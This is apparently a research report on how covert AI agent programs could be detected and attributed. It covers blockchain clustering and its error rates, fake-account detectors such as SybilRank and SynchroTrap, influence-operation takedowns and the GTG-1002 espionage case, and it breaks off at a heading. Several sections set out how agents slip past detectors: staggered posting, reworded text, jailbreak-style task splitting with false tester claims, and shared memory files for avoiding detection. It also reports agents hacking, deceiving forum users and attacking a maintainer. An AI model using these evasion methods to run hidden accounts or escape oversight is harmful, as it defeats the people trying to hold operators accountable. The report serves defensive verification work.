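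The variety of a wallet's purchases may be a better clue. On Solana, another blockchain, 95% of x402 payers sent at least 90% of their payments to one recipient. A wallet that bought weather data, translations and computing time from unrelated sellers would be unusual, though a person could still be choosing what it buys.

### From an address to a name

Investigators usually learn the name of a wallet's owner from an exchange that has checked its customers' identities. In the five-wallet example, the exchange could look up who withdrew the 500 USDC and who owns deposit address X. Investigators can also buy labels from analysis companies, or use names that owners have published, as with the wallet of the chatbot Truth Terminal. *Cryptocurrency Address Clustering and Labeling* (2020) found that the vast majority of accounts had no label.

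Blockchain records don't expire, so investigators can return to old payments when an address gets a new label. In a test by Korolev, Ethereum addresses on public lists, such as sanctions lists, had been active for a median of 529 days before they were listed.

The trace can stop in several places:

- **Mixers** pool deposits from many people and pay them out to other addresses. In *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* (2025), one way to link deposits to withdrawals depends on people using the same address for both. Software that creates a new address every time wouldn't make this mistake.
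- **Privacy coins** such as Monero hide the sender, recipient and amount, so there is little for an outsider to group.
- **Uncooperative exchanges** may refuse to answer, or may never have checked the customer's identity.
- **Transfers between blockchains** can break the trail too. Korolev tried to link owners across blockchains and failed, because the system's network had no connections between one blockchain and another.

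An agent might also never use an exchange. If it sold services for USDC and spent what it earned, its wallet could have no exchange withdrawal to trace, and the best lead would be a customer who knew who they were dealing with. A large program would probably still need ordinary money at some point, for example to pay staff.

### Error rates and the Bitcoin Fog case

Researchers can rarely measure the accuracy of clustering because they don't know who owns the addresses. In one exception, a flaw in a Bitcoin program exposed the addresses in 37,585 wallets, and Nick (2015) used them to test clustering rules. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016) reports that the common-input rule identified over 69% of wallet addresses. That figure measures how many addresses the rule finds, but not how often it joins addresses that belong to different people, which matters more when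 someone faces an accusation. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) says that researchers had no reliable data for measuring the accuracy of the change rule.

*Showing the Receipts* (2024), a study of ransomware payments, checked its labels against a second analysis company's data. Only eight of 1,013 addresses, about 0.8%, looked like false positives. This is encouraging, but the second company could be making some of the same mistakes, and ransomware payments, unlike a covert agent's purchases, have victims who can report them.

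The dispute over error rates reached a US court in the case of Roman Sterlingov, whom prosecutors accused of running the mixer Bitcoin Fog. They relied partly on Reactor, Chainalysis's clustering software, which his lawyers called "junk science". According to Accounting Today, the lawyers argued that Chainalysis couldn't state the software's error rate or point to peer-reviewed research on its accuracy, and the company resisted requests for the source code. Fortune (2024) reports that an expert from a rival company, CipherTrace, called the attributions "unverifiable" and noted that no standards body oversees the industry.

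US judges weigh whether a method has been tested, published, measured for error and accepted by other experts (Money Laundering News, 2024). Norton Rose Fulbright cites a 2023 committee note under which judges should get an estimate of the error rate "where possible".

Judge Randolph Moss let the jury hear the evidence, though he accepted that Chainalysis kept no central record of its errors and that some of its methods hadn't been peer reviewed. According to Conventus Law, he found that legal requests, leaked data and other tracing tools had confirmed Reactor's results, that Reactor was cautious about grouping addresses, and that nobody had identified a false positive despite its extensive use. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld Sterlingov's conviction and found the forensic evidence reliable enough (Keely, 2026, *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*).

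The lack of known false positives is weaker evidence than a measured error rate. Investigators tend to discover a mistake only when they follow up on an address, so they would miss an innocent address that was wrongly grouped but never investigated. The ruling also concerned Bitcoin, where investigators can use the common-input rule. A court would have less evidence to rely on if a verifier had grouped Ethereum wallets by how they were funded and then claimed that an AI agent controlled them.

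Outsiders can't easily check the software either. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorney-Eyes-Only Disclosure of Heuristics Used by Government in Analyzing Blockchain Transactions* (2023) quotes an earlier ruling in which Moss let Sterlingov's lawyers, but not Sterlingov himself, see the detailed rules. Those rules included the conditions that would stop Reactor from adding an address to a group, and Moss feared that people could use them to avoid detection. A government accused of hiding an AI program would probably ask for the same details, and disclosing them would help it hide later programs.

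## Detecting networks of fake accounts and synthetic identities

Like blockchain analysts, platforms with user accounts have to work out whether many accounts belong to one party. A covert program may need many accounts because platforms usually limit how many messages or requests each account can send. Separate accounts also prevent a single suspension from stopping every agent. If the accounts look independent, they form a Sybil network.

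Running many agents isn't suspicious in itself, since people do it openly on Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. According to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of roughly 88 each.

### What one controller has to reuse

An operator can use a language model to write a thousand different profiles cheaply, but still has to buy or reuse devices, home internet connections, phone numbers and bank cards for the accounts. If a program runs 1,000 accounts on 50 rented machines, 20 to each, a platform can link the accounts on each machine by comparing log-ins. It can also link 30 accounts whose subscriptions are charged to one card. But families, universities and libraries also share addresses and devices, so one shared resource is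 weak evidence that a single operator controls the accounts.

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) argues that attackers find it hard to vary their timing for economic reasons. They pay for machine time, and their customers often set deadlines, such as a certain number of "likes" within a few days. A covert research program has no such customers, so it could probably work more slowly.

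Sign-up controls make each account harder to create. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, but some of the agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested got past unexpected challenges. Phone verification codes are probably a better obstacle because each account needs access to a number, though operators can rent numbers.

### SybilRank and the friendship graph

SybilRank looks for accounts with few connections to real people. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, designed it for networks where both sides agree to a friendship. It works in four steps:

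1. Staff check a few accounts by hand and pick some that belong to real people. These "seeds" share a fixed amount of trust equally.
2. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends and receives whatever they send. An account's new trust is therefore the sum, over its friends, of each friend's old trust divided by that friend's number of friends.
3. The algorithm stops after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of accounts.
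4. It divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts. Human reviewers start at the bottom.

The method assumes that fake accounts have few friendships with real users, so little trust reaches them before the algorithm stops. In an example by Cao and colleagues, five real accounts and four fakes have a single friendship between the two groups. Two seeds start with 324 units each. In the first round, the seed with two friends sends each of them 162 units, and the seed with three friends sends each 108. After four rounds, the accounts stand as follows:

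| Account | Friends | Trust | Trust per friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, seed | 3 | 131 | 43.7 |
| Real, seed | 2 | 93 | 46.5 |
| Real | 3 | 144 | 48.0 |
| Real | 2 | 92 | 46.0 |
| Real, with a fake friend | 3 | 90 | 30.0 |
| Fake, with a real friend | 3 | 54 | 18.0 |
| Fake | 3 | 16 | 5.3 |
| Fake | 3 | 16 | 5.3 |
| Fake | 2 | 12 | 6.0 |

Every fake account ranks below every real one. If the algorithm kept running, all nine accounts would end up with 27 units per friend and the ranking would be useless, so it stops early.

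A few more friendships between fake and real accounts would also make the ranking less reliable. I repeated the calculation with each of the other three fakes befriending one of the three real accounts that have no fake friend and aren't the two-friend seed. Real accounts then get about 19 to 31 units per friend and fakes get about 16 to 25, so the highest-ranked fake outranks three of the five real accounts.

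SybilRank worked well on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with about 11 million accounts. Reviewers checked samples and estimated that about 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that users reported. Among accounts ranked just above those 200,000, the share of fakes fell to about 50% and then 10%, which Cao and colleagues attribute to fakes that had befriended many real users. They kept the number of missed fakes confidential, so outsiders can't calculate what share of all fakes SybilRank found.

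A covert program might not appear in such a ranking at all. Many marketplaces and code repositories have no mutual friendships to analyze.

### SynchroTrap and matching actions

SynchroTrap compares what accounts do and ignores their friendships. It records each action as an account, a time and a "constraint object", such as the network address the action came from or the page it targeted. Actions by two accounts match if they share the same object and happen close together in time, for instance within an hour.

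The system then divides the number of matched actions by the pair's total distinct actions. If two accounts each like ten pages in a week, and eight of those likes match, their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. SynchroTrap links pairs whose similarity exceeds a set threshold and groups all accounts connected by such links. At Facebook, staff treated groups of more than 200 accounts as malicious.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts at Facebook and Instagram. Its precision was 99% or higher in manually checked samples. In each of the three uses where a comparison was possible, Facebook's existing defenses had missed most of the accounts.

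These results are good evidence of common control, but not of fake identities or AI. Among the reviewed accounts used to promote Facebook apps, only 28.6% were fake. Attackers had taken over most of the others through malware or by tricking their owners. An ordinary fraud ring can leave the same pattern as a covert agent program, so an investigator who finds a cluster still needs evidence that a model is choosing the actions and evidence of who controls the accounts.

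Cao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how many accounts can act on one object undetected. For their example settings of one-hour windows over a week, I calculate a limit of around 10⁴⁹ accounts. That is too high to constrain an attacker, so the protection comes from the difficulty of spreading actions across more time and more addresses.

### Detection methods in 2026

It's hard to say which of these methods platforms still run, because they publish little about their current systems. Facebook kept SynchroTrap's thresholds secret even in 2014. Current research combines account details, the style of posts and signs of coordination among accounts. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), for instance, uses text and behavior to find bots driven by language models, and reports better results than 11 earlier detectors on two datasets.

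Bot-detection scores may be too high. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that benchmarks often inflate performance by using randomly chosen accounts for comparison. It recommends comparing bots with genuine users who post just as often, which is closer to the choice a platform's reviewers face.

The number of agents flagged on Moltbook depends heavily on the signal used. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for duplicate posts, matching activity times, similar names and agents replying to themselves, and found at least one of these signs in 3,734 of 27,270 agents (13.7%). In the clearest case, 136 differently named agents posted the same command to create a crypto token 2,411 times.

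*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) classed 66.1% of 174,458 agents as puppets. Most were flagged for making several posts less than a second apart or for repeating similar text. On a site built for AI agents, rapid posting is poor evidence that two agents share an owner, and a single agent could be flagged for similar text by repeating itself. A manual check of 200 flagged accounts supported 94% of the flags, but I would treat the 66% as a measure of spam-like automation. The test for synchronized posting, which is closest to SynchroTrap, flagged only 27 agents.

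### Whether language models help accounts hide

Agents built on the same model may behave more alike than people do. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025) describes a simulated social network in which ten agents promoted a political candidate among 40 ordinary users, also played by models. The ten agents' posts had an average similarity of about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for the ordinary users' posts. When the researchers told the agents who their teammates were, the proportion of their re-shares that went to one another rose from 82% to 96%. This re-sharing pattern would make the agents easier to find, but nobody had told them to avoid detection.

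An operator who does try to hide them can remove several signals. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, inserted campaigns of 5 to 20 invented channels into real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels. A language model wrote the campaigns' posts, so the researchers knew exactly which channels belonged to each campaign. They then tried several detectors:

- **Timing.** AUC was 0.95 to 0.97 when the channels posted within five minutes of each other. It fell to between 0.42 and 0.54, about the same as guessing, when they spread their posts over six hours.
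- **Identical text.** This detector was perfect on copied posts and no better than guessing once each channel reworded them.
- **Similar meaning.** AUC was 1.00 for every campaign in which each channel posted its message four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

The last detector did much worse when each channel posted a vague message only once a day. Its AUC was still 0.87 to 0.94, but at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. A threshold that caught 80% of the quietest campaign's channels also flagged 16.6% of the genuine ones. It flagged 30% of genuine "alternative-geopolitics" channels but only 2% of genuine Palestinian and Arab ones. A covert program whose agents buy data or test software would have no shared message to detect.

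The timing detector counted posts that fell in the same two-minute slots, while SynchroTrap uses an hour as its example window and also requires the actions to share a target or IP address. Staggering the actions over six hours would probably make SynchroTrap less effective too, though a platform could still see the shared addresses. Antonakaki and Ioannidis couldn't test the effect of shared addresses with public messages.

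SybilRank works less well when fake accounts befriend real people, and models seem to be good at building relationships. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), people exchanged messages with a model and a human for seven days without knowing which was which. They trusted the model more and complied with its request 46% of the time, significantly more often than with the human's. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), 70.2% of participants given the option to follow a model-run bot did so at least once.

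The results undermine the assumption that fake accounts struggle to befriend real people, although neither experiment ran SybilRank, and following a bot in a study takes less commitment than accepting a stranger's friend request. SybilEdge, which *Friend or Faux* (2020) tested on Facebook's network, may also be less effective against agents. It detects new fake accounts partly from how people respond to their friend requests, and that signal would be weaker if people accepted agents as readily as they accept each other.

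Models are less skilled at arranging whole networks of accounts. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that model-run accounts tend to remain isolated or weakly connected, which graph-based detectors can exploit. They found that detection got much worse once they trained agents to form more human-like networks. They simulated those links, so the result doesn't show that real people would accept them.

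### Synthetic identities

Some accounts require an identity document or number. Ruth Adler, the employee in the Fernhill example, used her own passport. To avoid exposing an employee, a covert program might invent a customer by joining a real identifier, such as a child's Social Security number, to a made-up name and date of birth. The Federal Reserve defines synthetic identity fraud as using a combination of personal information to fabricate a person or entity, in order to commit a dishonest act for personal or financial gain. The program might need only a working account, but the bank would still have a false customer on its books.

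The best way to check an identifier is to ask the authority that issued it. Through its eCBSV service, the US Social Security Administration tells a bank whether a customer's name, date of birth and Social Security number match its records, provided the customer consents. This should expose an invented adult identity that uses a child's number. It can't expose someone who has stolen all three details from one real person, so many banks also compare the applicant's face with the photo on an identity document, sometimes over live video.

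Deepfakes can get around that comparison. In November 2024, FinCEN warned that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, often used to get past identity checks. It listed warning signs such as a photo that matches an online gallery of AI-generated faces, identity documents that contradict each other, and an applicant who uses third-party webcam software during a live check. FinCEN also asked banks to include a standard phrase in their suspicion reports so investigators can search for these cases.

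Later official figures are broader. UK police counts of AI-linked fraud, for instance, don't show how many cases involved invented customers. A deepfake at a bank's identity check shows only that someone used AI to open the account, which a person could then run.

### Proof of personhood

A personhood credential would let people prove, without giving their names, that they are real and hold only one such credential. An issuer, such as a government, first checks that the applicant is a person who hasn't enrolled before. The person's phone can then send websites a cryptographic proof. In typical designs, a website always receives the same code for the same person, but different websites receive different codes. A site can therefore limit each person to one account, and sites can't combine their records to track someone across the web.

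The main advantage is that this limits the number of accounts without having to recognize fakes. To run 1,000 accounts on one site, a program would need credentials from 1,000 people, however convincing its agents were.

Critics worry about privacy because the issuer has to check for repeat applicants, possibly using biometric data that people can't change after a leak. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World, which scans people's irises to establish that they are unique, to temporarily stop collecting data in Spain. The other major concern is that people without a smartphone, accepted documents or a nearby enrollment center could lose access to sites that require a credential. Having several issuers would help them, but people might then collect one credential from each, which would weaken the limit.

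A covert program could also pay people for the use of their credentials, much as launderers recruit people to hold bank accounts. The credential shows that a person enrolled, but not that the same person is operating the account. Site-specific codes also hide links between accounts on different sites from investigators.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying each agent to a person or company that has passed know-your-customer checks. This would make fake agent identities more expensive and give investigators someone to hold accountable. But a developer could register its agents through a shell company with genuine papers, just as Fernhill opened its bank account.

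## Takedowns of covert influence operations as a precedent for attribution

Finding a network of fake accounts does not by itself reveal who runs it. Social media companies and governments have identified the operators of a number of influence operations, in which an organization hides behind invented people or news outlets to sway public opinion. These cases are the closest precedent for identifying the operator of a covert agent program, and several recent operations used AI agents.

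### Spamouflage and the wording of takedown reports

Meta removes such networks under its policy against coordinated inauthentic behavior, its term for groups of accounts that act together and mislead others about who they are. The policy concerns conduct, so Meta can delete a network before it knows who is paying for it. It then usually publishes a takedown report. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, First Quarter 2023* (Nimmo and Gleicher, 2023) announced the removal of six networks, including ones in Iran, China, Georgia and Togo.

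The reports vary in how precisely they identify the operator. Meta's *Q3 2023 Adversarial Threat Report* (2023) traced 4,789 deleted accounts to a network that "originated in China" but did not identify who in China ran it.

Attributing an operation can take years. Researchers at Graphika, an investigations firm, first identified a pro-Beijing operation called Spamouflage in 2019. Ben Nimmo, who was one of them and later joined Meta, told reporters that researchers had long suspected several clusters of fake accounts belonged to one operation but couldn't prove it (Michigan Public, 2023). By August 2023, Meta had connected the clusters, removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and linked them to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement.

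Meta believed that the operators had bought most of the accounts from commercial spammers in countries such as Vietnam and Bangladesh, according to DW, so the accounts' history pointed away from China. But the operators had not hidden the resources they shared. Although they worked from different parts of China, someone seemed to be supplying their internet access and content centrally, according to a passage of Meta's report quoted by The Washington Times (2023).

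Meta didn't name an agency, as Fortune (2023) noted. Outsiders could check that the posts resembled one another, but not the link to law enforcement, which presumably depended on log-in records that only Meta held.

### How the FBI traced Doppelganger

The evidence is much fuller for Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that ran copies of news websites, including those of *The Washington Post* and *Der Spiegel*. Fake social media accounts posted links to articles on the copied sites. In September 2024 the Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 of the campaign's web domains. The department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), sworn by an FBI agent, connects the domains to a Moscow public relations company called Social Design Agency (SDA), and SDA to the Kremlin.

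The investigation started from companies that sell domain names. Their records showed that four invented customers had leased many of the copied sites, and all four had leased imitations of *Der Spiegel*. The agent then combined several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Where it led | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency payments for domains | A cluster of wallets, funded from an exchange account that a man had opened with Russian identity documents | He told investigators that he moved money for strangers |
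| Card payments for other domains | Cards that US banks had issued to a US company with employees in Russia | Doesn't show who at the company, or which client, used the cards |
| Log-in times | Mostly Moscow business hours, roughly | Istanbul, Riyadh and Nairobi keep the same time |
| Rented servers | At least three layers of servers, one behind another | Shows an effort to hide, but not whose |
| Browser cookies | An email account for one of the campaign's brands, opened on the same device as an SDA employee's email | Covers one brand |
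| Translation invoices | File names in SDA's records that matched headlines on the fake sites | Requires SDA's internal files |
| Meeting notes | At least 20 meetings involving the Russian Presidential Administration | The agent had to work out some names from initials |

The payment records illustrate both the strength and the limits of the blockchain methods. Although the buyers had used a mixing service, investigators traced the payments to an exchange and from there to a name. But the name belonged to a middleman who claimed not to know his customers. A covert program could use a similar middleman.

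Working hours alone are weak evidence of where an operation is based. One of the invented customers leased domains between 4:22 a.m. and 6:08 p.m. Moscow time, and few offices open at 4:22 a.m. The hours are consistent with Russia, but they are also consistent with many other places.

The cookie match seems to be the best external evidence, because it led to a person at a named company. The invoices are stronger evidence, but they come from SDA's internal files. One from December 2023 included a file called "Middle East Coalition of US Allies Crumbles", nearly the same title as an article on the fake *Washington Post* site. The case that the Kremlin directed the work also rests mainly on internal documents, especially meeting notes by SDA's founder, Ilya Gambashidze. The notes refer to a senior participant as "SVK", whom the investigator identifies as Sergei Kiriyenko, President Putin's deputy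 chief of staff.

The European Union had already sanctioned SDA in July 2023, and the US Treasury did so in March 2024. These sanctions support the attribution, but governments share intelligence, so their findings may not be independent. The affidavit only had to show probable cause for a seizure, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. After the FBI told one of Gambashidze's relatives about the sanctions, the relative reported that Gambashidze had replied that what people said about him was "not completely true".

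### What "high confidence" means

Companies often give a confidence level with an attribution. They borrow the practice from intelligence agencies, which use it to grade the quality of their evidence. High confidence doesn't mean certainty, and companies rarely express it as a number.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models, and shows how much the conclusions can vary within one report. Six of them give a fair picture of the range:

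| Operation | What helped identify the operator | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | An instruction file named senior officials of the United Arab Emirates as recipients | Linked to UAE government officials, with high confidence |
| Radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | A tip from outside researchers | A coordinator for a Russian influence organization once run by the Wagner Group |
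| Iranian propaganda planning | Users mentioned their own employers and roles to Claude | Three named state institutions |
| About 70 fake news sites | All the sites shared one deployment identifier | A French advertising agency, customers unknown |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | One user rotated through 29 Claude accounts | One person in a named district, with no proof that the party he promoted was involved |
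| Political posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI; the same template also advertised shops | Operator unknown, "plausibly aligned" with the ruling coalition |

In the French case, the evidence leads only to a contractor. Anthropic found signs that someone with a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo might have commissioned some of the articles, but it couldn't identify a customer. An investigator of a covert agent program could easily have the same problem, correctly identifying the company running the agents but not the government or laboratory that hired it.

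Sometimes investigators have high confidence in one part of a claim and low confidence in another. In a separate surveillance case, Anthropic concluded that an operation recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria was aligned with the Chinese government, but had only low confidence that the user was a contractor rather than a state security officer. Under a treaty, whether the user was an officer or a contractor could determine whether the government had broken its promise or had failed to control a supplier.

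Nobody seems to have measured how often companies' high-confidence attributions are correct. That would require a set of cases in which the operators were later identified independently, such as through a leak or a trial, and there are few of these.

### What the model provider can see

Seven of Anthropic's nine investigations began with its own detection or inquiries, and two with tips. Anthropic describes its position as "upstream" of social media platforms. It can read drafts, instructions and plans before anyone publishes a post.

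The Iranian users hid behind virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers because Anthropic blocks access from Iran. A social network would have seen only that disguise. But to get help with official documents, the users had to give Claude context, so they told it where they worked and what their jobs were. Some of the documents also had their institutions' branding in the footer.

OpenAI also reported in May 2024 that the operators of both Spamouflage and Doppelganger had used its models. The FBI got records from Meta showing advertisements about US politicians that Doppelganger had apparently made with AI tools. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups accounted for about three quarters of influence operators' use of Gemini.

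Even a provider's customer records can mislead. In another of Anthropic's 2026 cases, criminals stole an organization's key for using Claude and ran attacks with it for about three weeks. An investigator who traced the key to its account would have found that organization, which was one of the victims.

### GTG-1002

The most discussed case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

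A person chose a target and started a software framework built around Claude Code. The framework divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate, and gave them to separate Claude agents. The attackers told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defenses. The agents scanned the target, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them, then stopped for a person to approve the next stage. In Anthropic's example, the agents worked for one to four hours to break in, while the person worked for two to ten minutes.

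Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based partly on request rates that reached several per second and partly on the agents reading far more data than they wrote. Speed alone rules out a person typing, but not a script sending prompts. Anthropic had better evidence in the requests themselves, where it could see the model deciding what to do next.

The targets had no such view. The attackers mostly used ordinary open-source hacking tools, so a target's logs would probably have shown familiar scanning programs but no sign that a model had chosen them.

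Anthropic's case for naming China is separate, and less of it is public. Anthropic expressed high confidence that the group was state-sponsored. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that the group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, and that its targets would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he couldn't disclose everything.

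The holiday is a better clue than the working hours, which would also fit Singapore or Manila. Both clues exist only because people had to keep approving the agents' work. If the agents had needed no approvals, they could have worked through the night and the holiday, and the logs would have contained much less evidence of who was in charge.

The Express Tribune reports that Beijing denied involvement. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of hacking groups and techniques, describes the attacker's connection to China as "likely". This is more cautious than Anthropic's wording, but the entry presumably relies on Anthropic's account, so it provides little independent confirmation.

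Several security researchers complained that they couldn't check any of this. Kevin Beaumont pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the network addresses and file signatures defenders use to look for an attacker in their own logs. BleepingComputer asked for technical details and got no answer, according to its story in the AI Incident Database. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research laboratories. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, welcomed the disclosure but wanted to know how often people had intervened and where the model had made things up.

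These complaints are reasonable, and they matter more for a verifier than for a company. Anthropic needed only enough evidence to ban some accounts, whereas a verification body accusing a government would have to persuade other governments, some of them friendly to the accused. Anthropic did publish indicators for many of its 2026 cases, so outsiders can confirm that the sites and accounts exist, but they still can't see the prompts.

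Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, would have expected a state group to build its own system because Anthropic was likely to notice the misuse. She concluded that the attackers wanted attention. This is speculative, since they may simply have wanted the best coding agent available. But her point about detection matters for covert programs, because Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude. An operator running its own model would keep the prompts, approvals and careless remarks on its own machines.

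### The undisclosed accounts on r/changemyview

In one well-known case, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They didn't tell the forum's users or moderators. Between November 2024 and March 2025, their accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some in the voice of invented people such as a trauma counselor.

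Reddit's systems had removed 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts by the time the forum's moderators told users about the experiment in April 2025. The researchers wrote in their draft paper that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

The experiment came to light because the researchers told the moderators about it in March, after they had finished collecting data, and not because Reddit detected it. The moderators complained to the university before going public. Nothing published suggests that Reddit had connected the 21 banned accounts to one another, or to Zurich, before the researchers came forward. A platform can remove most of a network's accounts one by one without learning that they are connected.

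This was an easier target than a hostile program would be. The accounts all did the same thing in one forum, and the few researchers running them had no obvious reason to put much effort into hiding them. The model seems to have written only the text, while a fixed procedure determined where to post it, so the accounts were closer to scripted bots than to agents. Agents that also chose their own forums and topics would have left a less regular pattern.

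### Swarms of AI personas

In January 2026, more than 20 researchers led by Daniel Schroeder and Jonas Kunst published a policy article in *Science* about what they call malicious AI swarms. They describe sets of AI-run personas that keep a stable identity and memory, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content, and adapt to how people respond, with little human oversight. They expect such swarms to evade detectors that look for copied text or synchronized posting. They want platforms to monitor continuously for statistically unlikely coordination, and propose a distributed observatory to share evidence of AI influence.

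The article is a warning and a set of proposals, so it can't show how common such swarms are. But one of Anthropic's 2026 cases has several of the same features. Supporters of the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, used a shared AI agent with long-term memory files that contained approved sources, banned words and ways to avoid detection. One user had the agent read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts and then pose as him in live political conversations.

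The users didn't share account infrastructure or visibly coordinate, which would count as evidence of independence in an ordinary investigation. They didn't need to coordinate, because the shared memory gave each of them the same rules. Anthropic could connect them through the shared agent platform, where it found the same playbook in every workspace. It traced at least four of the people to the group's official media outlets but couldn't verify how much control the leadership had.

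That suggests looking for the goals and rules that a swarm's personas share. The personas may differ in everything a reader can see, but someone has to distribute those shared instructions, and whoever hosts them has the evidence. Anthropic could read at least part of the instructions for the MEK network.

### How far the precedent carries

Influence operations have to reach an audience, which exposes them to detection. Doppelganger's operators hid their fake newspapers by showing a blank page or an error to anyone who visited a site's front page, so only the full address of an article worked. But they had to post those addresses where voters would find them. SDA planned 60,000 comments a month for France and Germany alone, or about 2,000 a day, and each would have given readers and platforms a chance to notice something odd.

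An agent program that does research, tests software or buys data has no audience. It may contact each website a few times and never publish anything. Nobody would look for its operator until something else aroused suspicion.

Exposure also forces influence operators to replace the accounts and sites they lose, and they tend to do so carelessly. SDA's planners expected to need "perishable" accounts and bought domains in batches from the same few sellers. Anthropic connected the 70 fake news sites partly because the operator had registered them within ten weeks and published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. A covert agent program might keep one set of accounts for years, because nobody is deleting them.

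The record of successful attributions is also a misleading guide to how often investigators succeed, because takedown reports describe only the operations that somebody found. Ten detailed reports could mean that investigators catch most operations or hardly any.

Since 2024, technical sophistication has become a less useful clue to who is behind an operation. The FBI agent took Doppelganger's layers of servers as a sign of state backing because they showed a high level of technical skill. In 2026 Anthropic warned that sophistication had "stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an attack, since AI gives individuals abilities that once required a team. A verifier who found a well-hidden group of agents couldn't assume that a large laboratory or a government had built it.

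Most of what carries over from the precedent applies once there is a suspect. Investigators could look for payments, devices and suppliers shared between the suspect and the agents, as the FBI did, and an insider's documents could connect a shell company to its parent. The Central African case also partly answers the complaint that nobody can check companies' attributions. The research group All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about the network, and according to Anthropic, the outside reporting independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. The group had been investigating the radio station without access to the prompts, so the attribution doesn't rest on Anthropic's records alone.

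## Publicly known autonomous agents and the traces they left

Outsiders can seldom verify who ran a covert operation, because few operators confirm their role. For a handful of AI agents, however, the operator has come forward or someone has exposed the platform's internal records, so anyone can compare the public traces with the operator's account or those records. Three cases are especially well documented: Truth Terminal, a chatbot that acquired a cryptocurrency fortune in 2024; MJ Rathbun, a coding agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer in February 2026; and the many agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

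| Case | What anyone could see | What companies would normally hold |
|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Posts and replies on X, transfers to and from its wallet, the price of a token it promoted | X's log-in records |
| MJ Rathbun | Pull requests and comments on GitHub with their times, a blog | GitHub's log-in records, the server company's customer file, prompts at several model providers |
| Moltbook agents | Posts and comments with their times, usually an owner's X account | Owners' email addresses, private messages between agents |

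### Truth Terminal

Andy Ayrey built Truth Terminal from an open Llama model, which he fine-tuned through conversations with a modified version of Claude, according to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave the bot $50,000 in Bitcoin. On October 10, an anonymous account replied to one of its posts with a link to a new token, GOAT, named after a joke in the bot's posts (BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025) gives the date). The bot endorsed the token. GOAT's total value then climbed to almost $300 million, and the bot's public wallet to more than $500,000, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*

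Without a statement from Ayrey, an observer could still have established the order of these events and which wallet gained. The gain is weak evidence of the model's abilities, because anyone can send tokens to a public address.

The observer could easily have been wrong about who made the decisions. CryptoSlate's *Autonomous AI agent earns $500,000 in crypto after spurring memecoin movement* reported that the bot generated its posts "without direct human control". But Ayrey told CIP that he selects among the model's continuations and steers it toward novel ones. IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* adds that he approves the posts and decides whom the bot interacts with. If so, Truth Terminal hardly counts as an agent, since the model wrote the words and a person chose which ones to publish. Rejected drafts don't appear on X, so approved posts look the same as unchecked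 ones.

It is just as hard to tell from outside who controls the money. IQ.wiki quotes a tweet in which Ayrey said he managed the wallet. *Truth Terminal*, written when the wallet held about $37.5 million, says withdrawals needed approval from both Ayrey and a council. The arrangement may have changed between the tweet and the article. A blockchain would show that someone signed a transfer, but not whether a council discussed it first.

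Andreessen apparently didn't rely on the public record either. Ayrey told the BBC that Andreessen contacted him privately to check that the bot was autonomous before sending the money. Andreessen didn't respond to the BBC's request for comment.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

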